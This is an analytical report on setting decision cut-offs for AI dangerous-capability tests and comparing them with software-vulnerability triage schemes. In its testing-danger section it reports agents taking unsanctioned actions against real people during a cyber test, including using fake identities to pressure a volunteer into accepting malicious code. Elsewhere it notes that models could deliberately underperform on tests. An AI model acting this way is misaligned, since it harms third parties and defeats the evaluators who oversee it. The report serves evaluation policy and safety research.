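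Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds give developers a rough scale for harm, though California's law counts harm from a single incident, while the cybercrime estimates are annual totals.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence in biology to support any number, so C_FN remains a judgement for the harm that worries developers most. It depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues use a public service run by the developer as the baseline and scale the expected harm down for vetted access. The expected harm can be higher for openly published weights, because anyone can copy them, retrain them and remove their safety features.

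A developer can also lift a restriction, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall published weights or undo an outbreak. This is a good reason to treat false negatives as worse than false positives, but only if the developer does go back and review the restriction. An unnecessary restriction does more harm every week it stays in place, so a provisional rating with a fixed review date has a lower C_FP than an open-ended one and can be justified at a lower probability.

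### Who should choose the cut-off

Deciding how much worse one error is than the other is a value judgement, and philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should make it. Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument that they cannot avoid it, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner would demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

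The obvious reply is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956) defended this reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a sample test. The evidence that the batch is free of live virus might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. If a scientist simply "accepts" or "rejects" the batch, one of those decisions will be wrong, but reporting the probability lets the vet and the doctor each apply the right standard.

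Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that reporting a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and would be hard to put into practice. Philosophers still disagree about who was right.

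Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), shifted attention to choices that scientists make well before they report results. One case is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times over twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. The last time, seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxins look safer and may lead regulators to set limits that are too loose, while calling them all cancerous may lead to limits that are too strict. People who see only the final count cannot tell that a pathologist made this choice.

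AI evaluators also face borderline cases, such as a laboratory protocol that is nearly right or a run that failed because a tool crashed. Suppose the graders in the worked example count every borderline answer as a pass. The test might then catch 99% of dangerous models but clear only 40% of safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous would be 15.5% after a positive result and 0.28% after a negative one. If a false negative were 5 times as bad as a false positive, a positive result would no longer justify safeguards. If it were 200 times as bad, a negative result would now be enough to clear the model. A decision-maker who still assumed the old error rates would make the wrong choice in both cases.

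Jeffrey's division of labour is still the better starting point for AI, because the same test result is used for several decisions. A 3% chance that a model is dangerous might be acceptable for release to vetted laboratories and far too high for publishing the weights. An evaluator who reports only "below the threshold" in effect applies one standard of proof to both decisions, as if the same evidence were enough to vaccinate a monkey and a child. Given Douglas's point, evaluators should give the people who decide a probability or a range, along with the test's estimated error rates and how the result changes if the borderline cases go the other way.

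Whoever sets the cut-off should answer to the people who bear the consequences of an error. On the related question of which companies need audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that stakeholders differ in which error they would rather tolerate. A developer loses revenue when it restricts a model, while the public would bear most of the harm from an attack. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is too much. They recommend that, until risk estimates become more reliable, companies use these risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

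When the cut-off is set matters as much as who sets it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that everyone agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, so that nobody argues about them once results arrive. This applies even more strongly to the cut-off, because someone who already knows that the result is 21% can choose a cost ratio of 3 or 5 to get the answer they want.

A score can also include an implicit judgment about how much worse one error is than another. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and deliberately gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are severe. That weighting is reasonable for harms with no legitimate use, like those in the index, but it would be harder to justify for virology, which has legitimate uses.

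### Objections to the formula

The most common complaint is that the probabilities are guesses. Sunstein (2024) takes this complaint seriously in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and asks on what basis anyone could put the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Treating all outcomes as equally likely does not help, because that assumption is as arbitrary as any other.

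However, Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty of this kind is rare. People can usually give at least a range, then look for the break-even point where the decision would change. In the worked example, where a false negative is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the developer should follow the test result for any prior between about 0.8% and 19%. An expert who puts the prior at 2% and one who puts it at 15% don't need to agree, because both would follow the test result.

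The test's error rates are a bigger worry than the prior. Kaur points out that evaluators can measure how often a test catches dangerous models only if they have a model known to have the capability, and almost no developer reports a result from one. If the test in the example caught 80% of dangerous models instead of 95%, a negative result would leave a 3.6% chance of danger, which is above the 2% cut-off. The test has to catch about 89% to meet the cut-off. A model that deliberately underperformed could push the true figure below that without anyone noticing. Evaluators should not use the test to clear a model at these stakes unless they can defend the claim that it catches nine dangerous models in ten.

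Some writers would drop probabilities. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls AI a prime candidate for a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey had objected that a closely related rule treats nature as a malevolent opponent. That objection is weaker for misuse, where a real opponent is looking for the weakest point, but no opponent decides whether a model has a capability in the first place. Sunstein offers a more useful test, favouring maximin when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. Narrow filters on weapons questions could meet that standard, but blocking nearly all of biology is much harder to defend.

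Another objection is that extreme stakes make the formula unusable. If a false negative could kill millions, C_FN might be a million times C_FP. The cut-off would then fall to one in a million, and no realistic test could clear a capable model. Two points answer this. The formula should use expected harm instead of the worst case, as in the definition of B, and developers can choose among many safeguards, each with its own cut-off.

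Suppose the safeguards that cost $50 million and prevent $400 million of expected harm consist of a narrow filter, which costs $2 million and prevents $300 million of the harm, and a broad block on biology, which accounts for the rest. The filter is worth applying at any probability above 0.7%, so the developer should keep it even after the negative result in the worked example, which gives a probability of 0.9%. The block costs a further $48 million to prevent a further $100 million of harm, so it is worth applying only above 48%. After a positive result, at 21%, the developer should therefore apply the filter but not the block. If the developer had judged the two as a single package, the cut-off would have been 12.5% and it would have applied both. When the stakes are high, almost any evidence justifies a cheap safeguard, but each expensive addition should be judged by the further harm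 it prevents.

The last objection is that precaution has dangers of its own. The mild form of the precautionary principle is that a lack of certainty does not excuse inaction. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applied it to "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage, and the cut-off formula is consistent with that. In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists issued the Wingspread Declaration, which went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. For AI, this would mean restricting every model until its developer had ruled out the danger.

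Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because it forbids creating risks, and both regulation and inaction create them. People think it gives an answer because they look at only some of the dangers, usually the new and vivid ones. A developer makes this mistake if it considers an engineered pandemic but forgets about Lassa fever.

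The formula avoids the paralysis because it includes the costs of caution, but a developer can still underestimate them. If C_FP includes only lost sales, the cut-off will be too low. C_FP should also include delayed treatments and the attacks that slower defenders fail to stop. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises erring on the side of safety when data are limited. That is sound advice for estimating an uncertain harm, but a developer whose C_FN already reflects this caution should not add more.

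## Deciding whether more testing is worth its cost

A developer whose model has tested positive on a proxy can act on that result or pay for a better test first. The better test may take months, require specialists the developer doesn't employ, or depend on access that outside evaluators rarely get. These limits lead evaluators to use proxies, but some are much easier to overcome than others.

### What tests cost in money and time

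Computing is the cheap part of testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let AI agents use up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt at its cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, a company that ran similar tests alongside, paid from under $1 to nearly $100. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000.

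Many evaluators still set lower token limits, which can make a capable model look weak. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Low limits hide a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the number at thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete 80% of those that take about four hours.

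Raising the token limit doesn't always improve a model's score much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on a set of security puzzles, yet a much higher limit barely improved its success rate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, recommends reporting a model's score at a range of budgets. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound. AISI also describes a way to choose a single budget, which is to pick the one with the lowest cost per success. That lowest cost is a good estimate of what an attack would cost, but a rich attacker might pay far more for one success, so an evaluator trying to rule out a capability should test with larger budgets.

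Tests that involve people are slower. Few prices for expert red-teaming, uplift trials and laboratory studies are public, but staffing gives an idea of the scale. The laboratory trial of novices involved 153 participants for up to eight weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months for one family of risks, models' attempts to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls.

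The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators usually get far less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. In a week, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try basic prompts. They usually can't design new tests, build supporting software or repeat failed runs, so they fall back on proxies however much money they have.

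What further testing can reveal also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. An evaluator who can test only the public version may measure its safety filters rather than its abilities, and limits on how fast users can send requests may leave too few results for a reliable estimate. Access to a version that doesn't refuse requests solves the filter problem, and letting the evaluator retrain the model on specialist data can reveal further abilities. Developers have reasons to hesitate, since wider access takes up staff time and could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. A long test can also delay the release or cover a version that differs from the final one.

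Governments may have no more leverage than private testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

### What a better test would be worth

In the worked example, a positive proxy result left a 21% chance that the model was dangerous, enough to justify safeguards if a false negative costs 5 times as much as a false positive. With the cost of a false positive as the unit, the expected costs of error are:

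- with safeguards: 0.79 × 1 = 0.79
- without safeguards: 0.21 × 5 = 1.05

A perfect further trial would show the developer whether it could lift the safeguards, which would remove the expected loss of 0.79 units. No trial can do better, so the developer should pay at most 0.79 units for one. Decision theorists call this figure the expected value of perfect information. If wrongly restricting the model for its whole life would cost $50 million (an invented figure), the limit is about $40 million.

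Waiting lowers the limit. Suppose the model will be in use for eight months, the trial takes six of them, the safeguards stay on meanwhile and costs accrue evenly. By the time the result arrives, the developer has already borne three quarters of the cost of a mistaken restriction. The trial can save only the rest:

0.79 × 2/8 ≈ 0.20 units, or about $10 million.

The table compares a perfect trial with one that catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones.

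| Time until the result | Value of a perfect trial | Value of a 90% accurate trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 month | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 3 months | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 6 months | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Speed matters more than accuracy here, since an imperfect one-month trial is worth more than twice as much as a perfect six-month one. Given these values, computing costs are also a poor reason for a low token limit. A developer with millions of dollars at stake can afford a $10,000 set of runs, especially one that finishes within days.

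Leaving the safeguards off until the result arrives would cancel the benefit of the six-month trial. The expected cost of those six months would be 1.05 × 6/8, or about 0.79 units, the same as the developer's cost of keeping the safeguards on for all eight months without a trial.

Like the proxy test, a trial has no value if no result would change the decision. If a trial detected only half of dangerous models and cleared 60% of safe ones, a negative result would lower the probability of danger from 21% to 18%, still above the 17% cut-off. Even the 90% accurate trial would be useless if a false negative were 50 times as bad as a false positive, because a negative result would leave a 2.9% chance of danger, above the 2% cut-off.

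### Testing in stages

Evaluators should run cheap, broad tests on every model and save expensive ones for cases where the result could arrive in time to change the decision. If the current probability that a model has the dangerous capability is above the cut-off for requiring safeguards, the developer should keep them on while an expensive test runs.

Evaluators can also save effort within a stage. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends a test once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, the software saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. Evaluators who had planned fewer runs would save less. Stopping early is also riskier in tests for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators can be looking for a single rare success, so the software requires more data when the estimated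 success rate is below 1%.

Access to a model can also increase in stages. Charnock and colleagues suggest that sending queries and reading answers may be enough for a minor update. They reserve full access to a model's internal workings for cases such as a leap in capabilities or a release that depends on the results.

Starting earlier can also make a slow trial worthwhile. Apollo Research explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. If the six-month trial in the example began four months before release, the result would arrive two months after it, and a perfect trial would be worth 0.59 units instead of 0.20. However, the trial would have to use an unfinished version. If that version is dangerous, the finished model probably is too, but a negative result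 may no longer hold after further training. The trial in this example is useful only if it clears the model, so the developer would need a quick final check that later training had not added the ability.

Evaluators who already work inside a company could start such a trial without negotiating access each time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The proposal mainly concerns how developers monitor and control their internal use of AI, but the same access would help with long capability tests.

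A costly test can become outdated almost at once. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which agents practise attacks. The result is good evidence of what these two models can do, but AISI will need a harder range to find the limits of models at least as strong. Anyone paying to build a test should therefore estimate how many future models will fail it.

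### Who should pay

The developer should normally pay for a trial whose results could justify lifting the safeguards on its model. The developer earns the revenue if the model turns out to be safe, and it controls the access and staff time that determine how quickly the trial finishes. It should not choose the evaluator or make payment depend on the result, since either would give the evaluator a reason to please the developer.

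The rule for late tests matters as much as who pays for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework that requires CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, to test a model before release, but lets the developer release it if CAISI misses a deadline. The requirement would then hold only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. It would also reward developers for cooperating slowly. If the safeguards stayed in place until the test was finished, developers would want to provide access and money promptly.

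That arrangement could be unfair to the developer, because an underfunded agency might leave a harmless model restricted for months. A sensible compromise would let the developer release the model with interim safeguards at the deadline and have someone outside the agency review any further delay. Small developers might also struggle to pay for a laboratory trial, so there is reason to base fees on revenue or have developers share a trial.

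### When the test is itself dangerous

A demonstration can cause the harm it is meant to measure. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had been running a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concluded that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

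AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities. This strong elicitation made the test both more informative and more dangerous. Errors in some task instructions also made success within the rules appear impossible to agents, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) links the incident to similar ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed.

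Experts disagreed about the main lesson. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that the agents hacked because they were asked to, and that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep using methods that nobody authorised. On either view, an evaluator should not rely on a model's restraint to contain a test.

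AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later, as it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them.

An evaluator can include this danger in the calculation by subtracting the expected harm of running the test from the value of its result. In the worked example, a 4% chance of an accident as bad as a false negative would cancel the six-month trial's entire value of 0.20 units. Isolating the test lowers that chance but can make the test less realistic. Sometimes the loss of realism is avoidable. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but an evaluator could put the tools inside a closed network instead.

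In biology, the records of a test can be dangerous even if the experiment is safe. Charnock and colleagues warn that full transcripts may contain hazardous information about particular pathogens, and suggest giving the transcripts only to evaluators with strong security.

### Why some costly tests are worth running anyway

The calculation so far includes only what a trial would reveal about one model, and leaving out what it would reveal about the proxies is a serious gap. If every developer correctly decided, for every release, that a full trial was too slow to be worthwhile, nobody would learn whether the proxies were right, and everyone would keep using error rates that might be wrong.

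Staged testing makes this worse if evaluators follow up only positive results. In the worked example, about 21% of the models that the proxy flags should turn out to be dangerous. That figure would be 18% if the proxy caught only 80% of dangerous models instead of 95%. An evaluator who ran full trials on ten flagged models would expect to find about two dangerous ones in either case, and would not notice that the proxy was missing four times as many dangerous models as expected. Evaluators can find these misses only by testing models that the proxy cleared.

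Testing cleared models at random would be inefficient, since only 3.6% of them are dangerous even with the worse proxy. Evaluators could learn more from models that scored just below the alert level, where misses are most likely. They could also compare proxy scores with performance on the fuller task across a range of models, which is informative even when no model is dangerous. In cyber, AISI is already developing ways to forecast the results of long, expensive runs from cheaper ones, and it can check those forecasts by doing some of the long runs.

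Sharing a trial makes it easier to justify. Suppose a six-month trial costs 0.5 units and one developer would gain 0.20 from it. The trial is not worth funding for that developer alone, but it is for three developers, who would gain 0.60 together if each learned as much about its own model. Each would still prefer to let the others pay, so a levy on developers or public funding would probably work better than voluntary contributions. Governments could organise this through an existing international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network, made up of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, finished its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. Jointly funding a trial would be a much bigger step, but joint guidance would help the members agree on a method.

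Validation studies should run on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, so that they don't delay releases and no developer can cancel a study because its own model looks safe. The organisers should record the proxies' predictions before the trial starts and publish the result even if the predictions fail. A study of how well a proxy predicts performance on the real task can remain useful after the models in it are obsolete, but evaluators would have to keep repeating it because newer models may succeed in different ways.

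## How software security rates flaws that no one has yet exploited

Software security teams have faced a similar choice for decades. When someone reports a flaw in a program, a team rates its severity to determine how soon engineers write a fix or administrators install it, a process called triage. Most reports arrive without a working exploit (the code or steps that turn a flaw into an attack), so the team must either presume the flaw is dangerous or wait for proof.

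Software security uses both conservative proxies and demonstrated harm, but for different decisions. Software companies mostly presume that a flaw of a dangerous type can be exploited, and fix it. Organisations that must install thousands of fixes on thousands of machines look for evidence of real attacks to decide which to install first.

### Rules that presume the worst

Many serious flaws involve memory corruption, in which a program writes to the wrong part of a computer's memory. An attacker who controls what the program writes may be able to make it run code they choose. In an advisory of 30 June, Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, rated the impact of such bugs high and used its standard wording for them: "we presume that with enough effort some of these could have been exploited".

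Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains why Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether a bug would be useful to an attacker. It rates the bug from the symptoms of the crash, such as the program using memory it has already released, and assumes any bug with those symptoms could be exploitable. This lowers the risk of a false negative and leaves staff more time to find and fix other bugs. An exploit would also have little value as a test, because Mozilla would fix the bug whether or not the exploit worked.

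Mozilla still requires proof that the flaw itself exists. When it first asked AI models to read code and point out likely flaws, they produced too many false positives for the method to be practical. In its current system, a model writes and runs a test case to reproduce each suspected problem, and the system dismisses any that it cannot reproduce. Mozilla therefore assumes without proof only that a real crash could be turned into a usable attack.

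Of the 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Most of the high-rated bugs could not compromise Firefox on their own, because the browser handles web pages in a sandbox, a process with restricted powers, and an attacker would need further bugs to get out. Some programmers objected that a bug without a demonstrated attack is only a potential vulnerability, and they are right that 180 is not a count of working attacks. But Mozilla's practice of rating bugs without a demonstrated attack does not explain why its security fixes rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, because Mozilla already followed that practice before the rise.

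Chromium, the open-source project on which Google's Chrome browser is built, has similar rules. Its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* list "Memory corruption in the browser process" as critical if web content can reach it, and do not require an exploit. Chromium aims to get fixes to all users in under 30 days for critical flaws and under 60 days for high-severity ones.

Chromium also has a rule for deciding when a bug is not a security issue. A defence called MiraclePtr is designed to prevent attackers from exploiting bugs in which the program uses memory it has already released. If a testing tool reports that MiraclePtr protects against a particular bug, Chromium treats that bug as an ordinary fault. The missing-step argument is sound here because engineers have a specific reason to think that a necessary step is impossible.

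The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw, in any kind of software, a base score from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as high and 9 or more as critical. When information about threats or the local environment is missing, the calculation uses values that "assume the highest severity", according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains it. The security writer anpa1200 points out that an organisation with 500 flaws that never enters whether exploits exist will score all 500 as if attackers were already using them.

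A base score therefore describes how bad a flaw could be, without estimating how likely an attack is. FIRST wants users to add information about threats and their own systems, but many stop at the base score. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US government's vulnerability database, calls this practice "simply incorrect".

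### Rules that require evidence of an attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). According to Risk Based Prioritization's *CISA KEV*, the catalogue lists a flaw only if there is "reliable evidence that execution of malicious code was performed by an actor" without the system owner's permission. Scanning for the flaw, researching it or publishing a proof of concept (code that shows an attack is possible) does not count.

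SecurityWeek reports that CISA also counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots, the decoy systems that researchers set up to attract intruders. CISA doesn't wait to learn how widespread the attacks are before it acts. In October 2026, it ordered federal agencies to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, within days, while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

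The browser makers also use evidence of attacks, but to decide which flaws to fix first. Mozilla sees no technical difference between high and critical bugs, and reserves "critical" for those that are public or that attackers are known to be exploiting. Chromium gives top priority to any flaw with a weaponised exploit or evidence of real attacks, whatever its severity rating, and aims to fix it within seven days.

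Chromium counts a weaponised exploit as a demonstration even if nobody has used it, while CISA requires evidence that someone has tried to attack a system. For AI, Chromium's standard resembles requiring an end-to-end demonstration in a laboratory, and CISA's resembles requiring a real-world incident. A policy that requires "demonstrated" harm should specify which it means, because only a laboratory demonstration can come before the first attack.

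A flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence that it is safe. In early December 2026, the catalogue held 1,814 entries with due dates, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS Version 4* reports evidence that attackers exploit around 12,000 flaws every month, more than six times as many. The two counts rest on different kinds of evidence, but the gap is too large to assume that attackers aren't exploiting an unlisted flaw.

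### Grades and forecasts between the two

Other schemes grade the evidence rather than recording a yes or no. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) records exploitation as none, public proof of concept or active. As Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* explains, users combine this grade with three other judgements: whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission and people's well-being. They use the result to decide whether to track the flaw, attend to it or act at once.

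Microsoft uses its Exploitability Index to rate flaws in its own products. For each flaw, Microsoft either reports that it has detected exploitation or forecasts whether exploitation is more likely, less likely or unlikely.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) replaces such words with an estimated probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It bases the estimate on data about past exploitation and updates it daily. The score doesn't measure how hard the flaw is to exploit or how much damage an attack would do.

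### How well the ratings predict attacks

Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* describes three ways to judge a rule for choosing which flaws to fix. Effort is how much work the rule requires, shown in the table below as the share of all flaws selected for fixing. Coverage, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

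Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws in any month. Empirical Security's 12,000 exploited flaws are about 5% of the roughly 239,000 published flaws that had a CVSS score at the time. The share ever exploited must be at least as high, because attackers move from one set of flaws to another.

*Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) found that the rule "fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more" selected about 35,000 flaws, somewhat less than half of those published. The rule's coverage was between 45% and 65%, little better than picking the same number of flaws at random.

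FIRST, which also publishes EPSS, later compared the two scores on about 139,000 flaws. It used an earlier version of EPSS and attacks recorded in the 30 days after 1 October 2023. Attackers exploited about 2.8% of the flaws in that time.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix CVSS 7 or more (2019 data) | Somewhat under half | 45–65% | 5–7% |
| Fix CVSS 7 or more (2023 data) | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
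| Fix EPSS 10% or more (2023 data) | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

EPSS requires far fewer fixes than CVSS, but at this cut-off it misses 37% of the exploited flaws, about twice as many as CVSS does. Out of 100,000 flaws, the CVSS rule would select 57,400 and catch about 2,270 of the 2,760 that attackers exploit. The EPSS rule would select 2,700 and catch about 1,750. Switching from the EPSS rule to the CVSS rule would therefore take about 54,700 more fixes to catch about 520 more exploited flaws, or around 105 extra fixes for each.

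As with AI safeguards, whether those extra fixes are worthwhile depends on how their cost compares with the harm they could prevent. A fix is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1% of the harm it would prevent if attackers exploited the flaw. A browser maker usually meets that condition, since one repair protects every user who installs the update. A government agency may not, because it has to test each update, interrupt services and repeat the work across many systems. Presuming that flaws are exploitable makes sense when fixes cost little, but an organisation that has to ration its effort is better guided by evidence of exploitation.

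These figures can make EPSS look better than it is and CVSS look worse. Coverage includes only detected attacks, so EPSS, which is trained on detected attacks, may do worse on hidden ones. Some flaws that look like false positives for CVSS escaped attack because people fixed them quickly. A low rate of exploitation after a fix doesn't show that the fix was unnecessary, just as a lack of misuse after an AI developer adds safeguards doesn't show that the model was harmless.

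### One flaw under each scheme

The ratings can differ sharply for a single entry in the public list of flaws. Mozilla's *CVE-2026-5731* (2026) covers 28 memory-safety bugs fixed in April 2026 in Firefox and Mozilla's email program, Thunderbird. Several appear in Mozilla's sample of bugs found with the help of AI models, including one that had been in Firefox for 15 years. CISA added an assessment to the entry, and the copy in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, also includes one from the software company Red Hat. The EPSS figure comes from Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-5731*.

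| Scheme | Result | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's presumption | Some of the bugs presumed exploitable | Could a determined attacker use this? |
| CVSS, scored by CISA | 9.8, critical | How bad could an attack be? |
| CVSS, scored by Red Hat | 8.8, high | How bad could an attack be? |
| EPSS, April 2026 | About 0.1%, 20th percentile | Will attackers exploit it in the next 30 days? |
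| SSVC inputs, recorded by CISA | Exploitation none, automatable no, impact total | What evidence exists, and what would an attacker gain? |
| KEV standard | Not met on CISA's assessment | Has anyone attacked a system with it? |

CISA and Red Hat reached different CVSS scores because Red Hat assumed that the victim has to do something, such as open a web page, and CISA assumed that the victim does not. Under Chromium's guidelines, memory corruption that a web page could trigger would be critical in the main browser process but normally high inside the sandbox.

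EPSS gave the flaw a lower chance of exploitation than about four fifths of the flaws it scores. This is consistent with the 9.8, because a flaw can be devastating to the people attacked through it even if attackers rarely use it. Browsers also tend to update themselves quickly, which probably makes their old flaws less attractive to attackers. The gap is even wider for another Firefox flaw, for which Wiz's *CVE-2026-4689* reports the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and an EPSS score of about 0.008%, or one chance in 12,500.

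The ratings are all compatible, but they measure different things, so substituting one for another leads to mistakes. A developer that fixed only flaws with high EPSS scores would have left these 28 bugs in Firefox for attackers to find. An administrator who treated every flaw rated 9.8 as an emergency would mostly be responding to flaws that nobody attacks.

### How AI changed the deadlines in 2026

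AI models find flaws faster, which leaves more to triage, and they help attackers turn a published flaw into an exploit. When a company releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong, and users remain exposed until they install it.

In June 2026 CISA gave civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reported that the shorter deadline was due in part to hackers' use of AI. *BOD 26-04* (CISA, 2026), the order that sets the deadlines, says that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". This is a forecast and does not measure how much time defenders have already lost. CISA changed its rule as a precaution, although the rule gives great weight to attacks that have already happened.

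The order replaced two earlier ones and moved agencies away from ranking flaws by severity alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Each deadline depends on whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and whether untrusted people can reach the affected machine over a public network. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the deadline for every combination of these four factors in its guide *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

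| Machine exposed | Attack automatable | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
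| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Evidence of exploitation shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows. In the last row, the deadline is already three days, so the evidence adds only a search for intruders. Precursors alone can therefore justify CISA's fastest deadline if a machine is exposed and attackers could automate an attack that gives them total control.

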